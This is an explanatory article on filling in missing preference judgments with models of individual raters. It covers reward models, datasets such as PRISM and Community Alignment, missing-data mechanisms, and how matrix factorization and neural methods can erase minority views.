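# Filling in and adding preference judgments with models of individual raters

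## What it means to fill in a missing judgment

Preference data records which of a language model's responses people favour. Developers use it to train chatbots to give answers that suit their users, and researchers use it to study where tastes and values differ. Each person in such a dataset has usually judged only a small share of the material. Some researchers therefore use models of the individual raters to predict the missing judgments, much as recommender systems use other viewers' ratings to predict how a viewer would rate an unseen film. Some also add judgments from simulated people.

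### How a choice becomes a reward model

In the simplest procedure, a person called a rater reads a prompt and two responses and chooses the better one. The prompt and its responses together are called an item. Actual procedures vary. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to write their own prompts and rate up to four responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 raters in five countries each chose one response out of four. Both are individual-level preference datasets, meaning they keep each rater's own judgments under a stable identifier. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), many of the best-known public datasets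 instead hold either one person's judgment per item or a single consensus label.

Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score r for how much people are likely to prefer it. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Developers then tune the language model to produce responses with high scores.

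Nothing in this formula refers to the rater. One r serves everybody, so, as Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, differences between people enter the model as noise around a ranking on which all supposedly agree. The per-rater version gives each rater u a separate reward function:

P(u prefers a to b) = σ(r_u(a) − r_u(b))

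A few dozen judgments are far too few to fit r_u from scratch, so the methods also use other raters' judgments. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of shared reward functions and describes each rater by nonnegative weights on them that sum to one. Only a few weights then have to be estimated from a rater's own judgments. But every r_u is a weighted average of the shared functions, so a rater whose taste none of them captures is modeled as a mix of other people's tastes.

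### The matrix and three things to do with it

A rater-by-item matrix has one row per rater and one column per item. In the invented example below, each item is a message from someone in distress with two replies, one secular (a) and one that appeals to religious faith (b). Zhang, Milli and colleagues use the same contrast to illustrate a conflict of values. A dot marks an empty cell.

| Rater | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
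|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | a | · | a | · | · | · |
| Bruno | a | · | · | a | · | · |
| Chen | · | a | a | · | · | · |
| Dalia | b | · | · | · | b | · |
| Emil | · | · | · | a | · | a |

Twenty of the thirty cells are empty, and real matrices are much emptier than this.

Imputation means predicting the judgment that a real rater would have given in an empty cell, for instance Dalia's on item 3. *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes the problem as completing a spreadsheet. Its motive is that a rater who never sees an item has no say in its label. Dalia is a real rater, so a judgment imputed to her is right or wrong. A researcher could check it by asking her, or could test the method by hiding one of her real judgments (a held-out judgment) and seeing whether the method recovers it.

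Augmentation means adding judgments beyond those of the recruited raters. These are usually whole new rows from simulated raters, which are language models that researchers have prompted or trained to judge as a certain person or kind of person would. Adding a sixth row headed "devout woman of 60" would be augmentation. No such woman took part, so her row can't be checked cell by cell, only compared with what a group of similar people would say. Language models can also be used for imputation, as when one answers as Dalia to complete Dalia's row.

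Pooling removes the rows and gives each item one label. On item 1, a majority vote yields a. A soft label would keep more information by giving each possible judgment a probability, here two thirds for a and one third for b. Majority votes are the common practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that reward models trained on majority labels favoured one response about as decisively on items where raters disagreed as on items where they agreed. Training on every rater's label separately did not fix this.

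Even a soft label loses information about individual raters that no later analysis can recover. Two thirds for a could come from two people who always choose a and one who always chooses b, or from three people who each choose a with probability two thirds. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) states the general result that once a dataset drops the raters' identities, only the choice probabilities remain, and many different populations fit them equally well. All the methods in the following sections therefore depend on data that records which rater made each judgment.

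Imputation can also change an item's pooled label. Only Dalia judged item 5, so its pooled label is just her choice, b. If imputation supplies an a for each of the other four raters, the soft label becomes 80% a. If those four predictions are correct, the filled column describes the group much better than the original.

### Three purposes and the errors each can bear

A prediction that is good enough for one use may be useless for another. To find out what Dalia thinks, we need her cells to be right, however accurate the predictions for Bruno are. An estimate of the share of a population that prefers option a can tolerate many wrong cells, as long as the errors in the two directions balance. Training a language model falls between these two uses. Random errors mostly increase the amount of data needed, but the model learns errors that lean one way.

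In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM raters after two years to talk to four chat models without knowing which was which. They then had GPT-4o simulate each person from their demographics and self-descriptions. The simulated raters reproduced the models' overall popularity almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, though high correlations are easier to reach with only four models. They were poor at predicting individual preferences. They picked a person's favourite model 40% of the time when they read that person's own conversations and 32% when they held their own, compared with 25% for guessing. A rough ceiling is 69%, the share of cases in which the raters' own rankings and scores agreed on a favourite.

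In the same experiment, one of the four models had learned from the pooled preferences of all PRISM raters, and another had also learned a representation of each rater. After the opening turn, people chose the pooled version 28.5% of the time and the personalised version 31.8%, against 22.0% for the model without this training. So most of the benefit required no knowledge of individuals, perhaps partly because PRISM has little data on each person.

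A method can also improve predictions of scores without improving predictions of choices. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrected for how each PRISM rater uses the scoring scale, since some people spread their scores widely and others bunch them. The error in predicted scores fell by 8.6%, but the share of correctly predicted choices stayed at 68.3%, because shifting or stretching a person's scale does not change which response ranks highest.

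"What a population prefers" has more than one meaning too. Suppose that on some item Amara, Bruno, Chen and Emil each score a one point above b, while Dalia scores b five points above a. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a would win about 59% of single comparisons, yet b leads by 0.2 points on average. Aiyer and Shao build on an earlier proof that one comparison per person cannot settle which response has the higher average, however many people take part. Repeated comparisons by the same person can settle it, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of one over the gap. Filling in a matrix still requires saying whether the result should estimate the win rate or the average lead.

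### Why raters disagree

Dalia may have chosen b on item 1 by mistake, because she read the task differently, or because she firmly believes b is better. Imputation should treat these cases differently, since only a stable pattern is worth predicting.

Some disagreement is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time. This fell to 59% when they had first called one response only slightly better. The sample is tiny, but *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites four language-labelling tasks in which raters contradicted themselves at a similar rate, about a quarter of the time. Some of these judgments may reflect no real opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a PRISM rater who scored the same reply to "Hello"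 at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Raters also disagree when the prompt or the rating instructions are ambiguous. When asked to "pretend you are a postgresql server", one model introduced itself as a database and another displayed a command prompt, and raters could reasonably favour either. Similarly, if the instructions ask for the more "helpful" response, one rater may take that to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive.

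The rest reflects real differences in taste or values, from the preferred length of an answer to whether a chatbot should discuss physical punishment of pets. In two preference datasets, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the items in one and 24% in the other, not counting items on which every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. They attribute most of this disagreement to matters such as length, complexity and unclear prompts, and a minority to errors in the responses. The researchers identified these causes by reading the items themselves, and they agreed with each other only moderately. Still, the finding casts doubt on the usual practice of treating dissent as error.

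*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a way to write this down. With u for the rater and j for the item, a rater's own sense of the right answer is

μ_uj = μ_j + δ_uj

where μ_j is what raters share and δ_uj is this rater's personal reading of this item. The recorded judgment also reflects how ambiguous the item is, the rater's general tendencies (severity, for example) and passing noise. Other raters' judgments of an item help to estimate the shared part, and the rater's other judgments help to estimate the general tendency. The difficult term is δ_uj, which is where a distinctive view of a particular item would appear. With one judgment per cell, nothing separates it from passing noise. A method can recover it only so far as it follows a pattern that shows up elsewhere in the matrix.

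Repeating items helps identify noise, but it cannot distinguish ambiguity from values, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency check. Noise also may not cancel out. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that more consistent raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, and that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The size of the effect may differ when raters choose between responses instead of rating prompts.

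### Minority views and demographic minorities

A minority view is a pattern of judgment that a small share of raters hold. Dalia holds one in the example. Suppose Bruno has the same age, nationality and religion as Dalia, but chose the secular reply to item 1. A model that knew only their demographics would have to predict the same answer for both. The useful grouping here is the rater type, a set of raters who tend to judge alike whether or not their demographics match.

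The clearest evidence from language-model preferences is a survey of 15,000 people by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, with nationally representative samples from five countries. In every country, substantial numbers of people favoured responses at each end of two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Knowing somebody's country would therefore still leave most of their preferences unknown. Raj tested six characteristics of PRISM raters, including age, education and politics. Only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained under 2% of the variation in one measure, which concerns how people use the scoring scale rather than what they prefer. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reports that adding demographic groups to a model of individual raters did not significantly improve its predictions of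 toxicity labels.

Demographics matter for some material. Xu and Jurgens cite studies in which raters' political and racial attitudes correlated with their judgments of toxicity, including their judgments of African American English. A minority view may therefore be the view of a demographic minority, but researchers have to establish this from the judgments themselves.

### Restored views or repeated ones

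The central question about all these methods is whether they recover views that nobody collected or just attribute the common view to more people. On item 3, for example, Amara and Chen both chose a, and Dalia never saw the item. If a method uses her two recorded judgments to predict b, it adds a view that the column lacked. If it predicts a because the others chose a, it records their judgment as hers and makes the agreement on item 3 look broader than before.

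Overall accuracy can hide the second outcome. Suppose Dalia would always choose b and the other four would always choose a. A method that fills all twenty empty cells with a is right in sixteen of them, or 80%, but wrong in all four of Dalia's.

There are signs that this happens in practice. Lowmanstone and colleagues filled in six datasets of subjective labels, such as offensiveness and politeness, and one widely used method lowered the variance of the judgments in all six. Removing noise would also lower the variance, so the drop doesn't prove that views were lost. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) provides evidence closer to language-model preferences. In its study of 32 trained raters and 4,200 preference judgments, a rater's distance from the consensus helped predict how hard that rater was to simulate, so the models may be worst at reproducing the people whose views most need preserving.

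Tests of simulated raters can reward the same failure. *AltRA-Test* (2026) examines a procedure for deciding whether a language model may replace a human rater, using artificial pools of ten raters divided into a larger and a smaller group. When the larger group dominated the pool, a model that ignored the smaller group passed, while one that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely did.

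## Checking the data before filling anything in

How well any method can recover Dalia's missing view on item 3 depends on what the dataset recorded about her and about raters with similar judgments. Before imputing, researchers should check five things: whether the data keep rater identifiers, how many judgments each rater gave, how many raters judged each item, how many items any two raters share, and why some judgments are missing. They can check the first four by counting, but for the last they need to know how raters came to judge the items they did.

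PRISM and Community Alignment differ on almost all of these points, and three other datasets widen the range. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduces Infinity-Chat, built from open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots. For 50 of the questions, it has 25 judgments of each response or pair of responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains over 40,000 comparisons for training reward models, covering general requests, science, code and 13 languages other than English. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings rather than preferences. In its main part, DICES-350, 123 people in the US judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply.

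| Dataset | Raters | Judgments per rater | Raters per item | Who wrote the prompts | Items two raters share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 (median) | 1 | the rater | almost none |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 (median) | 10 or more on 2,582 items | the collectors for some opening turns, otherwise the rater | some opening turns |
| Infinity-Chat | 2,296 | about 14 (mean) | 25 | earlier chatbot users | depends on how sessions were filled |
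| HelpSteer3-Preference | over 6,400 | roughly 20 to 30 (mean) | 3 to 5 | earlier chatbot users | almost none on average |
| DICES-350 | 123, of whom 104 passed quality checks | 350 | 123, or 104 after the checks | people provoking a chatbot | all 350 |

The two means come from dividing judgments by raters, so individual raters may be far from them.

### Identifiers and released labels

Filling in a rater's missing judgments requires knowing which judgments that rater made. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters in Anthropic's HH dataset, a widely used collection of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. That is almost 1,500 comparisons per person, far more than in any dataset in the table. But the release does not show which rater made which comparison (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026, *MixDPO*), so nobody can use those individual histories.

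Kirk and colleagues used PRISM's identifiers to link returning raters' answers in PRISM-X to their original survey profiles. Infinity-Chat's forms collected each rater's ID on Prolific, the recruitment platform, so the collectors could connect one person's sessions. Anyone using the data should confirm that the public files still allow this.

The individual judgments also have to remain in the data after processing. For HelpSteer3-Preference, each rater scored a pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues then kept the three scores that agreed most. They discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged and rounded them. If five raters score a pair 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, the procedure keeps 2, 2 and 1 and labels the pair 2, although the average of all five scores is 0. Two of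 the five raters preferred the first response, but the label does not reflect their scores. The procedure would discard a pair that had only three scores of 3, 3 and −1.

Wang and colleagues reason that a large disagreement means the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. This is plausible for the third of the data that concerns code or science, where a dissenter may have overlooked a bug, but less so for requests for advice. The filtering also makes raters look more unanimous than they were. Agreement in the final data, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa, reaches 0.89 (1 is perfect), and Wang and colleagues attribute part of that to removing outlying scores and contested pairs. Imputation based on the filtered labels can only extend the majority's view, so it has to start from the individual scores before filtering.

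Removing whole raters carries a similar risk. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of their 123 raters for low-quality work, for example because they had finished suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. A rater who sincerely thought all 350 conversations were safe would have met the second criterion.

### Judgments per rater

Even a simple trait is hard to measure when a rater has made few comparisons. Suppose a rater picks the longer of two responses half the time. With PRISM's median of 19 comparisons, the 95% margin of error on the observed rate is about 23 percentage points, so the rater could easily appear to strongly prefer long or short answers. The margin is 12 points with Community Alignment's median of 67 comparisons and 5 points with 350. Holding out some judgments for testing leaves even fewer to learn from.

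The counts can also overstate how much the data reveal about a rater's preferences. In PRISM, only the opening turn of a conversation compares different models. Every later turn offers two responses from the model that the rater scored highest in that first turn, and Kirk and colleagues found that these pairs were more alike and received closer scores. Opening turns account for 8,011 of the 27,172 comparisons, so about seven in ten comparisons are the less informative later ones.

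Even responses from different models may not differ in the way that matters. If every reply to a grieving user is secular, Dalia can't choose a religious one. Zhang and colleagues tested this problem on PRISM's prompts. An AI judge picked whichever response better fitted a given value, such as traditional or secular, and the researchers trained models on its choices. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, the trained models did little better than chance at expressing the value. When a single model instead wrote four deliberately varied responses to each prompt, the trained models beat the untrained one in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same AI judge scored the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from a set of responses but gives little evidence of how satisfied people would be. Community Alignment uses varied responses for this reason.

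The number of comparisons from each group of raters also needs checking. Imai and colleagues trained a small language model on PRISM and on Community Alignment, then grouped the raters by education. The model tended to distinguish less clearly between chosen and rejected responses for groups that had supplied few comparisons. An average over all comparisons hid this because those groups contributed so little to it.

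### Raters per item

The more raters an item has, the more likely its column is to include a minority view. If 10% of people hold a view, three randomly chosen raters have a 27% chance of including someone who holds it. The chance is 41% for five raters and 93% for 25. So most items in HelpSteer3-Preference would have no judgment from people with that view even before the filtering, while most in Infinity-Chat would have at least one.

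Measuring the group's size takes more raters. With 25 raters, the standard error on a 10% share is 6 percentage points, so the true share could be near zero or above 20%. With the 104 remaining DICES raters, the standard error falls to 3 points.

A dataset with many raters per item may still have few judgments from each rater. In Infinity-Chat, each rater judged about 14 of the 1,250 items, so about 99% of the matrix is empty. The data can reveal disagreement over a particular pair of responses, but they provide little basis for predicting how any one rater would judge another pair. Community Alignment is better suited to imputation because it has much more data from each person, though fewer raters for each shared item.

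Datasets of subjective labels vary just as widely. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) uses DICES-350 and four other datasets. In the offensiveness data, 262 raters gave about nine judgments per item, which fills 3.3% of the rater-by-item matrix. In the toxicity data, 17,172 raters gave fewer than five per item, which fills less than 0.03%. A method that succeeds on a full or nearly full matrix may have too few judgments to learn from at that density.

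### Items that two raters share

A method that uses only the matrix can find that two people judge alike only if they have judged some of the same items. In the invented example, Dalia shares item 1 with Amara and Bruno and shares no items with Chen or Emil. The only evidence in the matrix of how she compares with the others is that she disagreed with Amara and Bruno on item 1.

Raters who share only a few items can also match by chance. Two people who choose by tossing a coin will agree on all of their shared items one time in eight if they share three. In a pool of 1,000 such raters, about 125 would match a given person perfectly on three shared items, but only about one would on ten.

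If raters receive items at random, two raters who judge n₁ and n₂ of M items share n₁n₂/M of them on average. For two people with 25 judgments each in HelpSteer3-Preference, that is 25 × 25 / 40,476, or about 0.015 items. The real figure will be higher among specialists who work on the same kind of task, but most pairs of raters share no items. Overlap is much higher when the set of items is small. In the survey of 15,000 people that Zhang and colleagues ran separately from Community Alignment, each person saw 20 prompts drawn at random from 60, so any two people shared between six and seven prompts on average.

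Researchers have to count how many items any two raters share, because they can't work it out from the number of raters per item. Infinity-Chat's comparisons came in sessions of 20, and 25 people judged each pair of responses. If the same 25 people took a given session, they share all 20 pairs with one another and perhaps none with anybody else. If the software assigned the 500 pairs at random, two raters who each took one session share fewer than one pair on average.

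In PRISM, raters share items only by coincidence, because they wrote their own prompts and various models answered them. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of prompts with the same meaning, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious people all asked some version of "Does God exist?" People still preferred different things within such clusters. But most prompts don't match any other in meaning, so a method has to infer from the wording of past items what kind of response a rater favours, and use that to predict their preferences on items with new wording.

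Redefining the columns can create some overlap. If each column stands for one of PRISM's 21 models instead of a prompt, the average rater has filled in 14 of them. This matrix may show which models Dalia tends to like, but not which answer she would choose for a particular question. A model's scores also depend partly on what people happened to ask it.

Community Alignment combines both structures. Its collectors set some opening prompts in advance, and raters wrote every later prompt. For 2,582 of the preset prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses. This shared part contains at least 25,820 judgments, or 11% of the total. Researchers can use it to match raters by their choices and to test whether a text-based method does better than simple matching.

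DICES-350 allows the most thorough test. Because every rater judged every conversation, a researcher can hide 95% of the judgments, impute them from the rest and check every prediction, including those for raters with unusual views. Aroyo and colleagues note that with so many ratings per conversation, researchers can also simulate datasets of more typical size. But this test measures how well a method predicts whether people find a chatbot's reply unsafe. A method that does this well may not predict choices between two acceptable replies as well, because length and tone matter more there.

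### Why the cells are empty

Statisticians distinguish three ways data can be missing. *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques* (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2026) defines them for tables of personal data, and the definitions also apply to raters.

Judgments are missing completely at random if the chance that a cell is empty doesn't depend on the data. If software randomly assigns Dalia 20 of 60 items, her judgments on the other 40 are missing completely at random.

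Judgments are missing at random if the chance that one is missing depends only on information the dataset records. For example, Dalia may see only French items because her profile lists French as her language. The name is misleading, since her gaps follow a strict rule, but an analyst who takes language into account can still learn about her missing judgments from other French speakers who saw the items.

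Judgments are missing not at random if the chance that a judgment is missing depends on what it would have been, even among raters whose records look the same. Dalia might skip an item because she finds both replies disrespectful to her faith. The people who did judge that item are then a poor guide to what she would have said.

In symbols, let Y_obs and Y_mis be the observed and missing judgments, X the recorded facts about raters and items, and M the pattern of empty cells. The probability of M given all the rest is

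- P(M) if judgments are missing completely at random
- P(M | Y_obs, X) if they are missing at random
- P(M | Y_obs, Y_mis, X) if they are missing not at random

Researchers cannot use the observed data to tell the last two cases apart, because doing so would require the missing values. They have to judge from how the collectors ran the study.

PRISM mixes all three kinds of missing data. Kirk and colleagues treat a person's ratings as missing at random for the models that person never saw. Chance largely decided which models replied, so these gaps are close to completely random, although responses that failed or took over 30 seconds were also dropped. In later turns, the conversation continues only with the rater's favourite model, so a model's second-turn judgments come only from people who liked its first reply. An analyst can allow for this because the opening scores are recorded.

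The choice of topic is harder to handle. Raters chose whether to discuss anything they liked, something tied to their values or something controversial, and this choice strongly affected their prompts. Even after allowing for it, Kirk and colleagues found that identity predicted some topics. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, and raters born in the US asked about abortion more than those from any other region. Only 11% of the associations tested were statistically significant, so identity explains a limited part of who asked what. The dataset records these traits but doesn't reliably record the convictions that lead some Americans and not others to ask about abortion. Those convictions probably also affect which replies they prefer.

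### When raters choose what to judge

Matrix completion is a family of methods that fill in a table's missing cells from patterns in the observed ones, usually by assuming that a few underlying tastes explain most judgments. *Learning to Recommend Using Non-Uniform Data* (Chen and Bayati, 2021) points out that most proofs that these methods can be accurate assume every cell is equally likely to be observed. That assumption fails when raters choose what to judge.

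The reason takes only a few lines to show. Let e_uj be the prediction error for rater u on item j, P_uj the chance that any given observation falls in that cell, and N the number of cells. Fitting a model to observed judgments controls the error in the places where observations tend to fall, which is the sum of P_uj e_uj² over all cells. The aim of imputation is a small average error over the whole table, which is the sum of e_uj² divided by N. If every cell is equally likely, each P_uj is 1/N and the two quantities are the same. Otherwise, with p_min as the smallest of the probabilities,

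(1/N) Σ e_uj² ≤ (1 / (N · p_min)) Σ P_uj e_uj²

If the rarest cells are 100 times less likely to be observed than if every cell had an equal chance, the guarantee for the whole table becomes 100 times weaker. If raters never fill certain cells, p_min, the lowest chance of observing any cell, is zero and there is no guarantee. Chen and Bayati assume that p_min is above zero and suggest handling very sparse parts of the table by other means. In preference data, those parts may contain the least common raters.

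Correcting for busy raters and popular items is not enough. Chen and Bayati give an example with two raters and two items. An observation falls in the first rater's cells with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, and in the second rater's with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Each rater supplies half the observations and each item receives half, but each rater is more likely to rate a different item. Raters who pick their own topics create the same pattern on a larger scale.

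Chen and Bayati's method uses the chance of observing each combination of rater and item, and it improved predictions for less active users in their tests. But it assumes that this chance is unrelated to the judgment itself. Chen and Bayati say that cases where the two are related call for causal inference methods. A common remedy is to give more weight to judgments from people who were unlikely to provide them, but this works only if the data can explain who takes part.

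Selective judging can badly distort the preferences that appear in the data. Suppose 80% of raters would choose response a and 20% would choose b, but those who favour a judge the item half the time and those who favour b only a tenth of the time. The column then contains 40 votes for a to every 2 for b, so the share for b appears to be about 5% instead of 20%. Recruiting more raters makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Held-out judgments don't reveal the error either, because they come from the same people who chose to judge. If people with unusual views are the keenest to take part, the data can instead overstate how common those views are.

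### The cause of missingness and fairness between groups

Evidence on how much it matters in practice why values are missing is mixed, and it comes from a different kind of data. Bhatti and colleagues took three standard datasets, on credit risk, income and reoffending, and removed values at a rate of 50% in each of the three ways. In the missing-at-random version, disadvantaged groups lost more data. They then either deleted the incomplete rows or filled in the missing values by one of three simple methods, and trained four kinds of classifier on the result. They measured group fairness by differences between groups, for example in how often people received a favourable prediction, or how often those who deserved one received it.

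Bhatti and colleagues concluded that the cause of missingness had no significant overall effect on fairness. There were exceptions in the income data, where the gap between men and women depended on the combination of cause and filling method. The method of handling missing values had a more consistent effect. Deleting incomplete rows gave the fairest results on average, while filling in the most common value or values from the most similar people gave the least fair. The researchers suspect that later steps, such as training the classifier, cancel out differences between the causes. They also cite a 2021 study by Zhang and Long that did find a link between the cause of missingness and the fairness of predictions.

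This is only weakly reassuring for preference data. In these experiments, the gaps were in the facts used to make a prediction, and the outcomes were complete. In a rater-by-item matrix, the empty cells are the outcomes, so selective gaps distort them directly, as when 20% shrinks to 5%. Bhatti and colleagues also compared groups by sex, race or age, which may not match rater types. Their finding about filling methods is closer to the problem of imputing judgments, since using the most common value is the crudest way of giving Dalia the majority's answer. Deletion was the fairest option in those experiments, but it would not work here. No PRISM rater has judged everything, so deleting the incomplete rows would remove all 1,500 of them.

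## Predicting missing judgments from other raters

Deleting incomplete rows would leave almost no preference data, so researchers have to predict the missing judgments. Recommender systems usually use collaborative filtering, which *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) describes as predicting a person's unknown preferences from hidden correlations among people and items. For raters, this means predicting Dalia's choice on item 3 from other people's choices on that item and how their choices on other items compare with hers.

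### From averages to matrix factorization

The simplest method is to predict the item mean, which assumes that Dalia will judge item 3 as other people did on average. Amara and Chen both chose a, so the prediction for Dalia is a. This method needs only a few judgments of the item and uses no information about Dalia, so it would make the same prediction for any other rater. A more complex method has learned something useful about individuals only if it predicts better than the item mean.

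A similar-raters method gives more weight to people who have judged like Dalia before. If y is +1 for a choice of a and −1 for a choice of b, and s_uv is the similarity between raters u and v on the items they share, the prediction for rater u on item j is

ŷ_uj = Σ_v s_uv y_vj / Σ_v |s_uv|

The sums run over the other raters who judged item j, so the method needs people who judged both that item and some of the other items Dalia judged.

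Matrix factorization works with indirect links as well. It describes each rater u by a short list of numbers, x_u, and each item j by a list of the same length, z_j. To predict a judgment, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products:

ŷ_uj = x_u · z_j

One of the numbers might end up tracking how much a rater likes religious replies and how strongly an item brings out that taste. Nobody chooses these dimensions in advance. Training finds the lists that minimize

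Σ_observed (y_uj − x_u · z_j)² + λ (Σ_u ‖x_u‖² + Σ_j ‖z_j‖²)

The first part is the error on the judgments that raters gave. The second part penalizes large numbers, with strength λ. Without this penalty, a model with long lists could reproduce every observed judgment, including the careless ones, and still predict the empty cells badly.

### Filling one cell by hand

Dalia chose b on items 1 and 5. Amara chose a on items 1 and 3, and Chen chose a on items 2 and 3. For the similar-raters method, let the similarity of two raters be the average product of their judgments on shared items. Dalia and Amara share only item 1, where they disagreed, so their similarity is (−1) × (+1) = −1. Dalia and Chen share nothing, so theirs is 0. The prediction for item 3 is then

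((−1) × (+1) + 0 × (+1)) / (1 + 0) = −1

which means b. If the method ignored negative similarities, as it might if it looked only for like-minded people, it would have nothing to go on and would have to fall back on the item mean, a.

This example of matrix factorization uses one number per rater and one per item, with no penalty. If Amara's number is 1, items 1 and 3 must also have the number 1 to reproduce her two choices. Dalia chose b on item 1, so her number must be −1. Her prediction for item 3 is (−1) × 1 = −1, which is again b. The same steps fill the rest of the table in the only possible way, with b everywhere for Dalia and a everywhere for the other four raters.

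A penalty weakens the prediction. If every item keeps the number 1, Dalia's two judgments and λ = 1 give her −2/3 instead of −1. With 20 judgments she would get −20/21, so the penalty has the most effect on raters with few judgments. In models that add the item mean to the product, it pulls these raters' predictions toward the common view, as a later section explains.

Both methods predict b for item 3 only because of Dalia's choice on item 1. If she had clicked on a there by mistake, both would have predicted a. They also treat her as Amara's opposite in general, though the two may disagree only about religious replies. Telling these cases apart would require more judgments from Dalia and more numbers per rater.

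### Neural networks and the text of the items

Two variants change how the rater's and item's numbers combine. Kernel matrix factorization replaces the sum of products with a more flexible function. Neural collaborative filtering passes the numbers through a neural network, which can learn combinations that a sum of products can't capture. Both still learn an item's numbers from judgments of that item, so they can't predict judgments of an item that nobody has judged.

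A text model avoids this problem. In the Multitask design, which Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran proposed in 2022, a language model called BERT turns an item's text into a list of numbers, and a separate output layer for each rater converts those numbers into a judgment. Training counts only the outputs for which the rater gave a judgment. BERT learns which features of the text matter from all raters' judgments, but Dalia's output layer learns only from hers. The design can predict her judgment of a new text, but it has no output layer for a new rater.

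| Method | What it needs to predict Dalia's choice on item 3 | Can it predict an item nobody has judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Item mean | other judgments of item 3 | no |
| Similar raters | people who judged item 3 and share other items with her | no |
| Matrix factorization and neural collaborative filtering | a chain of shared items linking her to people who judged item 3 | no |
| Text model with one output per rater | the text of item 3 and her judgments of other items | yes |

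*Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) combined neural collaborative filtering with a language model to predict individual raters' toxicity ratings. Survey answers and past ratings improved the predictions, but demographic details added little beyond the survey answers. This fits the earlier evidence that past judgments often reveal a rater's type better than demographics do.

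### The first tests on subjective labels

In 2023, Lowmanstone and colleagues tried kernel factorization, neural collaborative filtering and Multitask on six datasets. Raters in these datasets had judged politeness, sentiment, offensiveness, hate speech and, in two of them, how widely people would agree with a social rule. The share of rater-text pairs with a judgment ranged from half, in a dataset with 100 raters and 400 texts, to about 0.3%, in a sentiment dataset with 1,481 raters.

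The researchers first hid 5% of the judgments and measured each method's error in predicting them. Neural collaborative filtering had the smallest error on four datasets and Multitask on the other two, while kernel factorization never came first. The errors were often large. On the five-point sentiment scale, the best method's typical error was 0.90 points. The researchers also left the item mean out of the comparison, so we can't tell how much any of the methods had learned about individual raters.

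The drop in variance mentioned earlier came from filling the matrices with neural collaborative filtering. Agreement with the majority label did not always increase after filling, and it fell on politeness and offensiveness. On the 25-point politeness scale, this could happen if the predictions clustered near the middle without having exactly the same score.

The researchers' prompts to chatbots contain a more direct view of what happened to minority judgments. They list the percentage of raters who gave each label to four statements, before and after filling. In this dataset, 50 of the 100 raters had judged each statement, so subtracting the real judgments from the filled column gives the 50 predicted ones. One statement was that enrolling a child in classes without permission is hurtful:

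| How widely would people agree? | Real judgments | Predicted judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Occasionally | 7 | 0 |
| Controversial | 27 | 40 |
| Common | 14 | 10 |
| Universal | 2 | 0 |

Nine of the 50 real raters chose "occasionally" or "universal", but the method never predicted either label. On this statement and two others, it never predicted a label that fewer than a fifth of the real raters had chosen. On the fourth, where real raters split 22 to 28 between two labels, the predictions split evenly. Four statements are a small sample, and part of the cause may be that the method had to give a single label for each cell. If a rater has a 14% chance of choosing "occasionally", that label is never the best guess. Still, the first three statements' columns each gained 50 raters but no additional minority judgments.

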